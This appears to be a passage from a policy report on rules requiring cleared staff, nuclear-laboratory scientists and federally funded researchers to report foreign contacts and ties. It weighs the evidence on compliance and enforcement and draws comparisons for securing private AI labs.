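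The best-supported reading is that DCSA received far fewer reports that it didn't regard as incidents, for reasons it hasn't made public. It could narrow down the possible reasons by publishing the kinds of report it sets aside each year and the number of companies that send reports. For now, the yield is a poor measure of performance, because a company could raise its own by telling employees to report only when they are certain. DCSA would then lose the early, ambiguous reports that let it connect one approach with another.

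### What cleared staff leave out

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has studied compliance with reporting duties for more than 20 years. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, interviewed security and management staff in 20 government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. The rules required people to report worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues, but very few did. Most reports to security offices came from people reporting themselves, with a few from supervisors and even fewer from coworkers. The researchers had no precise counts.

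People in the focus groups said they would report a clear threat. They hesitated to report a colleague's drinking, debts or other personal troubles because they couldn't see what these had to do with national security, and they feared harming the colleague. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Participants still thought the duty was reasonable and wanted to keep it, but they asked for clearer rules on what they had to report and what was left to their judgment.

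Two spy cases in the study show what a report can achieve. A coworker saw Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building and reported it. Investigators then found that Pollard was regularly removing secrets, which he gave to Israel. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, who belonged to a spy ring in the Navy, saw him copy a sensitive communications line and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work and told nobody before his arrest. Pollard's coworker had seen an obvious breach of the rules, which is much easier to report than contact from a friendly consultant.

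Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of behaviours that people must report, with examples of each, and confidentiality for those who asked for it. The directive that followed in 2017 lists specific events, but it also calls for cleared staff to report a colleague's alcohol abuse, apparent mental health issues and "any activity that raises doubts" about the colleague's eligibility. These are close to the grey areas that the focus groups had found difficult.

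Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues at PERSEREC later tried to measure the gap in *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019). They started with events that the Defense Department already knew about, such as failed drug tests and arrests, drawn from five databases covering various periods between 2014 and 2017. They used Social Security numbers to find the same people in the department's security clearance system, then looked for a security report about a matching type of behaviour within one, two or six months of the event. If they found none, they counted the event as unreported.

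| Known event | Share with no matching security report |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | 66–73% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 82–92% |
| Arrest | 86–93% |
| Arrest warrant | 86–96% |
| Protection order | 86–95% |
| Positive drug test | 91–98% |
| Discharge for drugs | 65–99% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 81–99% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 80–99% |

These numbers are startling, given that the events leave a paper trail. Some of the missing reports may exist, since the method would overlook any that a security manager filed late or under an unexpected heading. Even so, it would have to have missed a very large share of reports for compliance to be good.

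The study doesn't directly cover foreign contacts. Dickerhoof and colleagues explain that many reportable matters, such as unreported blackmail and foreign roommates, don't appear in any database they could use for comparison. The failures they measured involved people neglecting to pass on information the organisation already had, such as a soldier's failed drug test, which the laboratory and his commander may both know about. But if an engineer deletes a message from a false recruiter, the organisation never knew about it.

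Foreign contacts could have a higher reporting rate because the focus groups' main objection, informing on a colleague, doesn't apply to a stranger. The rate could also be lower because a stranger leaves no record that a security manager can check. The study is less useful for estimating that rate than as evidence that a rule alone doesn't ensure compliance. One of its recommendations was to feed known events into the clearance system automatically, which would work for arrests but not for a conversation at a hotel bar.

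### Who checks that companies report

DCSA inspectors are supposed to visit sites that hold classified material every 12 months and most others every 18 months. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 sites were due an inspection and the agency completed 3,618, or 38%. GAO used these figures when it said in April 2026 that DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required inspections. The number completed rose to 4,634 in fiscal 2025, which would be about 48% if as many sites were due as in fiscal 2023.

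DCSA officials told GAO that for every year an inspection is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many security weaknesses. In September 2025, DCSA's records listed 1,032 open weaknesses at contractors, 137 of them related to reporting. That category covers failures to report suspicious contacts, but also problems with other reports and with reporting procedures, so it doesn't show how many companies fail to report foreign approaches.

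Small sites get especially little attention. A central office oversees about 5,000 sites that hold no classified material, and in June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff. All 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA's regional personnel criticised the office, citing too few staff and poor responsiveness. It would probably oversee a software company whose few cleared employees read secret documents only at government offices.

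The representatives also work with a database that is slow, often unavailable and hard to search for trends. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on a replacement and to finish it in fiscal 2028. In 2023 it asked the Defense Department for hundreds more field staff, but the department had not acted on any of the proposed options by September 2025. The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, and by August 2026 it had reassigned some staff to industrial security and was planning new inspection intervals. Longer intervals would raise the percentage of inspections done on time even if inspectors visited no more sites.

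Companies do report some of their own failures without being inspected. DCSA had 815 security violations on record during fiscal 2025, and contractors had reported most of them, typically after classified information appeared on an unclassified computer. Hiding such a spill is risky because it leaves traces that others may find, but a company takes almost no risk by discarding an odd email.

### What compulsion yields

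The duty gives DCSA tens of thousands of reports a year and a legal basis for asking companies how they collect them. Far less is publicly known about approaches to AI labs. A company can't lawfully keep a suspicious approach to itself to avoid embarrassment, and DCSA can compare reports from companies that wouldn't discuss their security with each other.

It is much harder to tell how much of this comes from the duty to report. Cleared companies also train their staff, employ security officers and depend on the government for contracts, so many would presumably report some approaches voluntarily. Contractors had a duty to report throughout fiscal 2023 to 2025, yet the number of reports rose by about 14% and then fell by 31%. Something other than the existence of a rule must explain much of that change.

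The number of approaches that nobody reported is missing from all these figures. In simplified form:

incidents identified = hostile approaches × share reported × share DCSA recognises

DCSA can count only the hostile approaches that are reported to it and that it recognises. Suppose it recognised every one it heard about. If contractors' staff reported 35% of approaches, as employees did in MITRE's LinkedIn experiment, the 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 would imply about 8,300 approaches. If staff reported only three in 57, as with the recruitment email that MITRE received in 2022, the total would be about 55,000. Neither rate comes from the contractors in DCSA's figures, and the true number could lie outside this range.

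Inspectors can check that a company has a reporting procedure and has trained its staff, but not whether an engineer deleted a message instead of reporting it, so more inspections wouldn't show whether staff report the contacts they receive. Arrest figures don't show this either. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau had arrested a record number of spies from four countries, a claim NPR couldn't verify. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many people an investigation had forced out of the country and how many networks it had exposed. A contact report can help expose a network even if no one goes to court.

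A fairer test would send the same simulated approaches to cleared and uncleared employees who do similar work at the same company. The difference between the two groups' reporting rates would roughly estimate the duty's effect, although people with clearances also receive more security training and may be more cautious to begin with. The test would also need to include innocent messages, as MITRE's trial did. Otherwise the duty would look like a complete success even if it simply made cleared staff report every foreigner who wrote to them.

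## What happened when US nuclear weapons laboratories required contact reports?

Many scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories, like many AI researchers, depend on colleagues abroad. GAO's *National Security Controls Over Contractors Traveling to Foreign Countries Need Strengthening* (2000) estimates that staff at four Department of Energy laboratories made about 3,800 foreign work trips a year. About 1,500 of these were to "sensitive" countries, such as Russia and China, which the department considered a risk to national security. The department encouraged international work because it gave American scientists access to advances elsewhere and lowered research costs, but many of the travellers knew nuclear secrets.

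In July 1999, during a spy scandal, the Department of Energy issued a rule requiring staff with security clearances to report close relationships with people from sensitive countries. By April 2001, it had replaced the rule with a narrower one, after admitting that the first had caused confusion.

### Directive 61 and the scandal of 1999

President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 in February 1998, after seeing intelligence that China had stolen secrets from the weapons laboratories. Until then, the Department of Energy had spread its counterintelligence work across many offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Counterintelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*, the directive created a single office under a senior FBI official who reported directly to the energy secretary. It also required the department to include counterintelligence goals and performance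 measures in its contracts with the organisations that ran the laboratories.

In March 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, for allegedly failing a polygraph test. Officials also accused him of not telling them about certain contacts with people in China. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58 charges.

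The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) published its own report that June, after its panel and staff had interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. The panel said the department had the worst record on secrecy it had ever encountered, and that department officials had been "grudging and belated" in carrying out Directive 61. It broadly agreed with the intelligence agencies that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but it dismissed claims that China had stolen nuclear weapons technology wholesale.

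The panel thought that the attitudes of laboratory staff would protect secrets better than any law or organisation chart. But it found a deep-rooted culture of low regard for security and, at times, hostility to it. Such a culture seriously hinders a contact rule, because often only the employee knows about a friendship.

Reform was slow. In 2000, Department of Energy inspectors found that 10 of the 18 counterintelligence recommendations left open a year earlier had still not been closed. Congress had by then created a new agency inside the department to run the weapons programmes, with its own counterintelligence office, although the department already had one. A government review in 2003 found progress on basic tasks, but it also found that the two offices sent laboratories contradictory messages and misrouted sensitive information about investigations.

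### The "close and continuing contact" rule

The news agency AP reported that the 1999 rule covered 67,000 workers cleared to handle defence secrets. The listed countries included China, Cuba, North Korea and all the former Soviet republics, but also Israel, India and Taiwan.

*DOE's Close and Continuing Contact Rules*, a critical commentary by the activist Los Alamos Study Group, reproduces the official definition. A contact was close if it involved affection or personal obligation. It was also close if the two people spent private time together, even in a public place, and sensitive professional and personal information came up. Employees didn't have to report a single sexual encounter if they expected no further contact, the other person hadn't asked for sensitive information, and nothing suggested an attempt to exploit them. They always had to report a second encounter with the same person,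 even if they didn't know the person's name.

The rule defined reportable sexual contact more precisely than reportable friendship. LASG pointed out that two scientists who spent a night together at a conference would probably see each other at the next day's sessions, so the exemption would seldom help them. It also argued that staff who couldn't tell when a pleasant acquaintance became a "bond of affection" would be safest reporting every foreign acquaintance or avoiding foreigners altogether. LASG opposed the laboratories' secrecy and gave no figures on friendships the rule had ended, but its account of the incentives is plausible.

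The Department of Energy then rewrote the requirement. It defined a sensitive-country national as a citizen of a listed country or an employee of that country's government or institutions, so a French physicist working for a Russian institute would have counted. Permanent US residents, including Russian citizens, didn't count unless something suggested that a foreign intelligence service was involved. Staff had to report a personal relationship only if it had lasted, or was likely to last, for months or years and involved an emotional bond or the sharing of private information.

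The Department of Energy's *Reportable Contacts FAQ* gave everyday examples of what employees had to report. An employee did not have to report chatting about sport with a family from a sensitive country at children's football matches, but did have to report a friend from a sensitive country if they went to baseball games together and the employee confided in him about a failing marriage. An employee whose friend of 20 years was a Chinese citizen living in the United States usually had to report her only once, and not at all if she was a permanent resident. The department also stopped asking for reports of contact with relatives, so naturalised Americans no longer had to report calls to their parents.

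In a table of reportable situations that came with the restatement, the Department of Energy (2001) told staff not to ask about someone's nationality if the question would be unnatural. "The DOE is not tasking you to gather information on individuals," it said. Some relationships would therefore go unreported, including those with people who hid where they came from. But a spy could lie if asked, and employees didn't have to interrogate people they had just met.

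| Situation | Report if the person is from a sensitive country? | Report if the person is from another foreign country? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional contact through the department's work | Yes; a trip report may be enough | No |
| Lasting personal relationship, in person or online, except with family | Yes | No |
| Significant business or financial relationship | Yes | No |
| Foreign money pays for a trip abroad | Yes | Yes |
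| Someone without authorisation seeks classified or sensitive information | Yes | Yes, and also if the person is American |
| A foreign intelligence service seems to be seeking the employee's cooperation | Yes | Yes |

Under the rules in the table, staff must report a suspicious request from anyone, including an American go-between who starts asking about warhead design. But whether they must report an ordinary relationship depends on the other person's country, so the table doesn't cover a German or British go-between who spends a year becoming a friend before asking for anything.

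### What travellers reported

The laboratories also questioned staff after foreign trips, and these debriefings are better evidence of actual approaches than the contact reports. GAO found more than 75 incidents of attempted espionage against travellers from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge in fiscal years 1995 to 1999.

During one presentation abroad, people from the host country asked a traveller about a specific nuclear isotope and its relation to US weapons. Other travellers reported offers of sex, searched hotel rooms and tampering with computers. One traveller's wife told him by telephone that she would be playing bingo on a bus trip. Soon afterwards, someone in his hotel lounge mentioned the trip, and the next day another person asked him what bingo was. At a meeting in a sensitive country, the host's organiser pounded on a wooden wall panel until it opened to reveal a mass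 of video equipment, then changed the tapes.

Route Fifty's *GAO* (2000), a press report on the study, describes 75 cases in 1,500 trips to the 25 sensitive countries, or one for every 20 trips. That overstates the rate, because GAO estimated 1,500 such trips a year, while the 75 cases cover five years and include incidents in other countries. If travel was steady, staff made about 19,000 foreign trips in those five years, or roughly 250 for each known incident. Even this is a poor guide to the risk, because the laboratories tracked attempts differently, the department hadn't maintained its travel database properly, and counterintelligence officials believed that debriefings revealed only a small portion of what happened.

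The figures also don't show whether the contact rule worked, because it began less than three months before the study period ended. They do show that debriefings can bring in reports without relying entirely on travellers to come forward. A traveller who wouldn't call the security office about a remark in a hotel lounge might mention it if asked.

All four laboratories had seven kinds of control:

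- assessments of foreign intelligence threats
- security training
- approval of travel requests
- briefings before trips
- checks of papers and presentations for classified or sensitive information
- debriefings after trips
- written trip reports

Most of this effort went to sensitive countries, and face-to-face briefings for travel elsewhere were rare. Officials said they concentrated on these countries because they were short of staff. Each laboratory had between two and seven counterintelligence officers. But travellers were approached in similar ways in other countries, sometimes by people who were not from sensitive countries. At a lunch in one nonsensitive country, a person from another nonsensitive country asked a traveller about nuclear weapons and about a new assignment that few people knew he had.

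Only Livermore required its counterintelligence office to approve trips to sensitive countries. One employee had withheld information at an earlier debriefing, so the office stopped him from returning to a country he had visited repeatedly. Livermore and Oak Ridge also had specialists check whether a trip might reveal sensitive subjects. These reviews changed only a few trips a year, which suggests that a narrow check can stop risky travel without blocking much scientific exchange. GAO wanted every laboratory to adopt both kinds of review and give more attention to travel to nonsensitive countries.

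### The price in science and morale

Objections came from officials as well as activists. Even the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the harshest official critic of the laboratories' security, said the laboratories owed much of their vitality to recruiting from the widest possible pool of talent, including immigrants. It warned that cutting them off from unclassified work with other scientists would harm scientific progress and national security in the long run.

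In March 1999 Richardson asked a working group of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (1999) to assess the balance between security and science in the laboratories' programme for foreign visitors. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) also addressed this balance. The policies it lists include a July 1999 memorandum in which Richardson exempted facilities with no classified work from the new notice on foreign visitors, which contained the close contact rule. The exemption protected scientific exchange at those facilities, but it also meant that the rule did not cover researchers there who had valuable unclassified knowledge.

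The board answered the general objection by pointing to NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It said both had advanced science while keeping a respectable security record, and it called the contrast with the Energy Department "a controlled experiment of a sort". The comparison is weaker than that, because the three organisations do different work and have different secrets. It shows that good science and reasonable security can coexist, but not that a contact rule would be harmless.

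In the restatement, the department told staff it didn't want people to feel "continually uncomfortable with the thought of being under constant scrutiny". Its FAQ says employees were free to date foreign nationals, and that the counterintelligence office would delete a report if the person reported turned out to be a permanent resident. Government guidelines also limited what the office could collect about Americans and permanent residents, and the office reviewed its records every year. But it couldn't guarantee anonymity to someone who reported a colleague.

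The department's decision to rewrite the rule is fairly strong evidence that the complaints about vagueness were justified. The evidence of harm to recruitment is weaker, because the board and LASG relied on judgement and gave no figures for resignations or declined job offers.

### From reporting to prohibition

Cleared laboratory staff still have to report foreign contacts under the government-wide directive, which, unlike the 2001 rule, counts permanent residents as foreign nationals. Since 2019 the department has also banned some relationships. Paul Dabbar, its under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in February 2025 that he had found that researchers could legally work for China while employed at a national laboratory (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

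The Department of Energy's *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020), which replaced a 2019 order, forbids department employees and laboratory contractors' staff from joining talent recruitment programmes run by "countries of risk", with no exemptions. Berkeley Lab's *Foreign Government Talent Recruitment Programs* names the countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Other ties to these countries, such as jobs, research funding and honorary posts, need an exemption from the energy secretary or a deputy. The department's own employees must disclose a proposed activity before they begin to discuss it. The order doesn't cover unpaid help with a joint paper meant for publication, so much ordinary scientific work is unaffected.

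Access to the laboratories is also tighter. In November 1999, Congress temporarily barred citizens of sensitive countries from non-public areas, under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*. The present ban is narrower but has no end date. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and nuclear weapons factories. Senior officials can waive the ban case by case if they certify to Congress that a visit serves national security. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6222*, the ban took effect in April 2025 and doesn't apply to permanent residents.

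At the other laboratories, citizens of those four countries need checks against government records before they start. An under secretary or a designated official must also approve any access they get to restricted technologies. They can't host other visitors from sensitive countries. Anyone who hosts a foreign scientist must understand the visitor's work and report suspicious activity. An informed host is more likely than a guard to notice when a question goes beyond the project, though the host may also be the visitor's friend and co-author.

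At the hearing, Dabbar supported barring citizens of adversary countries from every national laboratory unless officials granted a waiver. Senator Tom Cotton, who also wanted a wider ban, said that 8,000 of 40,000 foreign visitors were Chinese or Russian. FYI, a science policy news service, wrote that many had presumably come to use scientific instruments that the department shares with outside researchers. Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary, feared that new limits would affect "open science", research that scientists intend to publish. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, said that China would benefit if the US either ignored the problem or shut out foreign scientists. She proposed clear standards for visiting researchers and a faster process for those who accepted them. She also said that China often steals knowledge of what doesn't work, which security specialists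 fear it will also steal from AI labs.

Richmond said she had been approached herself, in a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work, but she didn't say who sent it. Senator Martin Heinrich added that the administration had just laid off 1,800 department employees, some with clearances, and that financial distress was probably the leading warning sign that someone could be recruited. The employer's own decisions create that risk, and a rule about foreign friends does nothing to reduce it.

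The argument continued in a June 2026 letter in which Lee and Cotton described Chinese nationals as "infiltrating" the laboratories (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They cited department figures for fiscal 2025: about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment, 1,300 on long research assignments and 1,900 on short visits. These figures count the people the department admitted, not those who passed on secrets, so they can't support the claim of infiltration.

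### Where the comparison with an AI lab breaks down

| Feature | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Private AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign scientists | High, mainly through travel, visits and joint research | High, and many are permanent staff |
| Valuable knowledge that fits in a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary of what is secret | Classification law and a government list of sensitive subjects | Mostly the company's own rules |
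| Source of authority | Government contract, and clearances for many staff | Mostly the employment contract |
| Who receives a report | A counterintelligence officer on site who answers to the government | The company's security team |
| Checks on the other person | Government intelligence and law enforcement records | Mainly public sources, unless the government helps |

The resident officers would be hard for a company to copy. Under the Department of Energy's current intelligence order (2026), the department must agree to the appointment of each laboratory's senior counterintelligence officer. The officer works for the contractor that runs the laboratory but also reports to the department's intelligence director. If the officer and the laboratory disagree about a foreign visitor, more senior officials in the department decide, so a laboratory director can't overrule a warning alone. At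 an AI company, the security team and the managers who want to hire or collaborate usually answer to the same chief executive.

But government control doesn't remove the fear of reporting. In September 2025 the department moved its insider threat programme into the same intelligence office, which could discourage scientists from reporting contacts. A similar mix of duties could have the same effect at OpenAI.

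An AI lab's researchers may have more in common with scientists at the Department of Energy's unclassified laboratories than with weapons designers. In 2000 the department wanted to excuse a few of those laboratories from counterintelligence briefings and debriefings because they did no national security work. GAO called this "troublesome" because their scientists still had proprietary or sensitive information that foreign intelligence services might want. Unpublished AI training methods are the same kind of information. But the department could require briefings through its contracts with the laboratories, whereas an AI company without such a contract would hold them only if it chose to or a law required it.

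The relationship rules would also cause far more trouble at an AI lab. If 10 people on a team of 50 were Chinese citizens on work visas, and the lab applied the 2001 rule on professional contacts to its own staff, the other 40 would together have 400 working relationships to report, not counting any with outsiders. The rules on suspicious requests would need far less adaptation, because they apply regardless of the other person's nationality.

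## What rules govern university researchers' foreign ties, and what has enforcement done?

A professor who studies language models seldom needs a security clearance, so the contact rules for defence contractors and weapons laboratories don't apply to her. But if she takes federal research money, she must disclose her foreign posts and income, and she can't join certain foreign recruitment schemes. These rules are mandatory, unlike NCSC's August 2025 guidance for academia. If she breaks them, she can lose the grant or her job, and prosecutors have brought criminal cases against a few researchers.

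The current rules are based on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which the first Trump administration issued in January 2021. It directed funding agencies to strengthen and standardise what researchers disclose, and the Biden administration later endorsed it, according to the University of Oklahoma's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33*. Agencies already had disclosure requirements, but in December 2020 the Departments of Defense and Energy had no written procedure for enforcing theirs. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), an audit of the five agencies that provide 94% of federal funding for outside research, found that neither department had finished one by August 2025.

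The National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) set out the details. According to a summary by AAU, an association of American research universities, its principles were to protect both security and openness, to be clear enough for well-intentioned researchers to comply easily, and to avoid fuelling xenophobia. Most later disputes have been about clarity and xenophobia. In August 2022 Congress wrote several of the requirements into law in the CHIPS and Science Act.

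### What researchers disclose and certify

In February 2024, the White House science office defined a foreign talent recruitment programme as any programme, position or activity that comes with compensation directly from a foreign source. The University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* reproduces the definition, under which compensation includes cash, research funding, free travel, honorary titles and career help. Funding agency staff must stay out of all such programmes, but researchers on grants need only avoid "malign" ones, according to Counsel Stack's *Requirements for foreign talent recruitment programs*.

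A programme is malign if it meets two conditions. First, its sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other the secretary of state adds), an organisation based in one, or an organisation on certain US lists. Second, the programme must involve at least one of a set of listed acts. Northwestern University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* summarises these acts, which include passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers, hiding the programme from the funder, leaving the US university's name off publications, and signing a contract that the researcher can't end.

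| Subject | Who discloses or certifies | When |
|---|---|---|
| No part in a malign programme | Each senior or key researcher | With the proposal, then every year of the award |
| Researchers know of that rule and have certified | University or other applicant | With the proposal |
| Research security training | Both the researcher and the applicant | Training within the 12 months before applying |
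| Outside posts and research support | Researcher, on forms that all agencies share | When applying and during the award |
| Foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more from one source in a year | University, to the Department of Education | In periodic reports |

George Mason University's *Malign Foreign Talent Program Certification* (2026) is a short form on which researchers enter their name and certify that they aren't party to a malign foreign talent programme at the time of submission. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, introduced new certifications on 2 December 2025, including one for training, according to NSF (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research, adopted the shared forms in January 2026 and required the training certification from 25 May, according to NIH (2026).

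A second audit, GAO's *Research Security* of October 2026, found that NIH had implemented 14 of 15 federal requirements. The one it had not implemented would require certain universities to certify that they run research security programmes.

An agency that doubts a disclosure can ask the university for the foreign contract. If the contract interferes with or duplicates the funded work, the agency can remove the researcher, or reduce or end the award. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must prove its allegations by a preponderance of evidence (more likely true than not) and should let the researcher respond and appeal where practicable. An agency can refer deliberate concealment to investigators or seek to bar the person from federal awards.

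Universities may also have to pay when their employees' foreign ties go undisclosed. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it hadn't disclosed employees' ties to Chinese institutions on NASA and NSF projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). The Department of Education has also investigated several universities' reports of foreign money. It has begun publishing donors' names, and AAU sued over this in October, according to the National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*.

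### From an invitation to a grant application

Daniel studies machine learning at a public university in Ohio on an NSF grant. A dean in Hangzhou he has never met emails him an offer of a visiting professorship for two months each summer, with $50,000, a flat and a small research budget. The grant rules don't require Daniel to tell anyone about the email, and he can reply and start discussing terms. His duty to disclose begins when he has a foreign post or research support to list on a grant form. Pending support counts, so he might have to list a firm offer, but he doesn't have to list a stranger's message. An engineer with a security clearance might have had to report the same email at once.

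Daniel first visits Hangzhou to give a talk at a conference. The CHIPS and Science Act exempts talks, publications, conferences and open scientific exchange from the ban on malign programmes. The exemption doesn't apply if an institution on certain Pentagon lists funds, organises or manages the event, so Daniel has to check whether his host is on one. One of these lists, the Section 1286 list, named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran in July 2026.

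Daniel likes the department and accepts the post. It's hard to say whether he has joined a foreign talent recruitment programme. The definition covers any paid position, but the University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* lists sabbaticals and visits as a scholar as exempt if they don't conflict with the funding agency's interests. One summer in Hangzhou looks like an exempt visit, while a paid post that renews every year looks more like a programme. Either way, he must list the post and the research budget on his next application.

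The contract's terms matter more than the programme's name. If the contract requires Daniel to recruit two of his graduate students into the programme, or to omit his Ohio affiliation from his papers, the programme is malign because its sponsor is in China. He then has to give up either the post or the grant. The same clause in a contract with a university in Zurich wouldn't make the programme malign unless that university was on a US list, though Daniel would still have to disclose the job.

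If Daniel hides the contract, NSF might find it by comparing his forms with public sources, such as a paper that gives his Hangzhou address. But if the dean only wanted to hear about unpublished methods, he could have asked over dinner during the conference, and Daniel's forms would not have shown it. The main weakness of copying the university rules at an AI lab is that the lab could collect a complete list of its staff's outside jobs and still know nothing about the strangers who write to them.

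### What NIH found and who lost their jobs

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIH received allegations about 667 scientists between 2017 and March 2025. NIH staff contacted universities or other employers in 263 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 263 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 233 | 89% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 190 | 72% |
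| Undisclosed award from a talent programme | 139 | 53% |
| At least one serious violation | 228 | 87% |
| No violation | 7 | 3% |
| Scientist removed from NIH grants | 173 | 66% |
| Scientist dismissed or resigned | 116 | 44% |
| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

The 87% figure covers only cases in which NIH had enough reason to contact an employer. Among everyone accused, the share is about a third, though 41 reviews were still open. A serious violation here means hidden research money, a hidden talent award, or an undisclosed patent or financial interest. NIH doesn't have to show that the scientist gave anyone secrets.

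Universities imposed most of the punishment. By June 2020, 54 scientists had lost their jobs, according to Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*. The total has since more than doubled, and about 39 people have left their jobs for each one convicted in court.

A scientist facing allegations depends heavily on her university, because it holds the grant and usually responds to the allegations. People from universities and civil society groups told GAO that universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of defending a researcher. NIH officials said scientists could appeal without their university's help, but none ever had.

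Scientists were also more likely to lose their jobs when their own institution had reported them (45 of 81 cases, or 56%) than when NIH staff had spotted the problem (45 of 130, or 35%). Universities may simply be reporting people they have already decided to dismiss. Even so, a researcher who remembers an old contract and knows these figures may hesitate to mention it to the research office.

About three-quarters of the 263 scientists described themselves as Asian, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Valdez and colleagues say the high share of Asian scientists isn't surprising given the Chinese government's recruiting efforts. GAO found no significant difference between races in the share of NIH cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence that scientists were treated equally once a case had begun, but it can't show whether the agencies were fair in choosing whom to investigate.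 If they looked less closely at white scientists with hidden contracts in Germany or Israel, those scientists would never have entered the data. GAO did find a significant association between race and being investigated, even after adjusting for citizenship and year, but said this alone doesn't prove discrimination.

The CHIPS and Science Act forbids agencies to target people by race, ethnicity or national origin. None of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards against such targeting worked. NIH and NASA agreed to make that assessment, NSF said it would consider it, the Department of Energy disagreed, and the Defense Department didn't comment.

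### The case for the investigations

More than half of the cases involved a talent award that the scientist had hidden, so NIH was responding to a real problem. A funder can't tell whether it is paying for work that a foreign university has already paid for unless the applicant discloses the second contract. The government recovered or secured agreements to repay $36.9 million in 50 cases, and the Justice Department had to resolve only six of them.

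In July 2026, Patricia Valdez, who leads NIH's work on research integrity, told a House committee that the effort had also improved behaviour (Valdez, 2026, *Protecting American Innovation*). She said allegations had fallen substantially since 2018 and 2019. Institutions' own disclosures had grown from just over 10% of reported cases to more than half, which she attributed to stronger oversight, greater awareness and a shared commitment to research integrity.

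The earlier figures from Valdez and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for much of that growth:

| When NIH contacted the institution | Cases the institution had reported | Cases from NIH staff or the FBI | Institutions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 20 | 138 | 13% |
| 2020–2024 | 61 | 44 | 58% |

Institutions reported about 10 of these cases a year in the earlier period and about 12 a year in the later one. Their share rose mainly because NIH staff and the FBI brought far fewer cases. The figures don't show that institutions became much more willing to report, but they don't refute Valdez's account, because they leave out allegations that NIH closed without contacting anyone.

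The fall in allegations is also hard to interpret, because scientists may have started disclosing their contracts or investigators may have looked for fewer of them. GAO's October audit of NIH found that, beyond a required assessment before an award, NIH generally checks disclosures only when someone makes an allegation. NIH therefore has no good estimate of how many hidden contracts remain.

### The China Initiative

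The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Over three years it charged at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review analysis that The Daily Northwestern (2025) cites. About 75% of the cases had produced no conviction by December 2021, though some were still in progress.

The Justice Department had a poor record of prosecuting academics. Its figures from September 2021, in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), show 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), which carried the same article, adds that the government offered no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four. According to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, the government had admitted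 something similar in a November 2020 report, when there were three convictions.

Other tallies are higher, probably because they run later or count more kinds of researcher. Law360's *'Overheated'* counts nearly two dozen academics whom prosecutors charged, mostly over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators. Law360 counted more dismissals than convictions. Prosecutors dropped one group of cases without explanation, and court documents later revealed that some people inside the FBI had doubted the prosecutions were wise.

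Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor and US citizen, spent a year as a defendant, accused of fraud and other crimes over ties to Chinese entities that he had allegedly failed to disclose. Agents handcuffed and jailed him, and he faced up to 20 years in prison, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. A judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022 after prosecutors decided they couldn't sustain them, FYI reported.

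Some prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of false statements and tax offences, and courts also convicted scientists at Emory and Ohio State. Lying to a funder can be a crime even when no espionage is involved. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) notes that a few verdicts outside universities involved clear economic espionage. Former Justice Department officials told CBS News that they brought the academic cases to deter researchers from hiding ties that China could exploit. Allison Lerner, a former NSF inspector general, has defended treating nondisclosure as serious.

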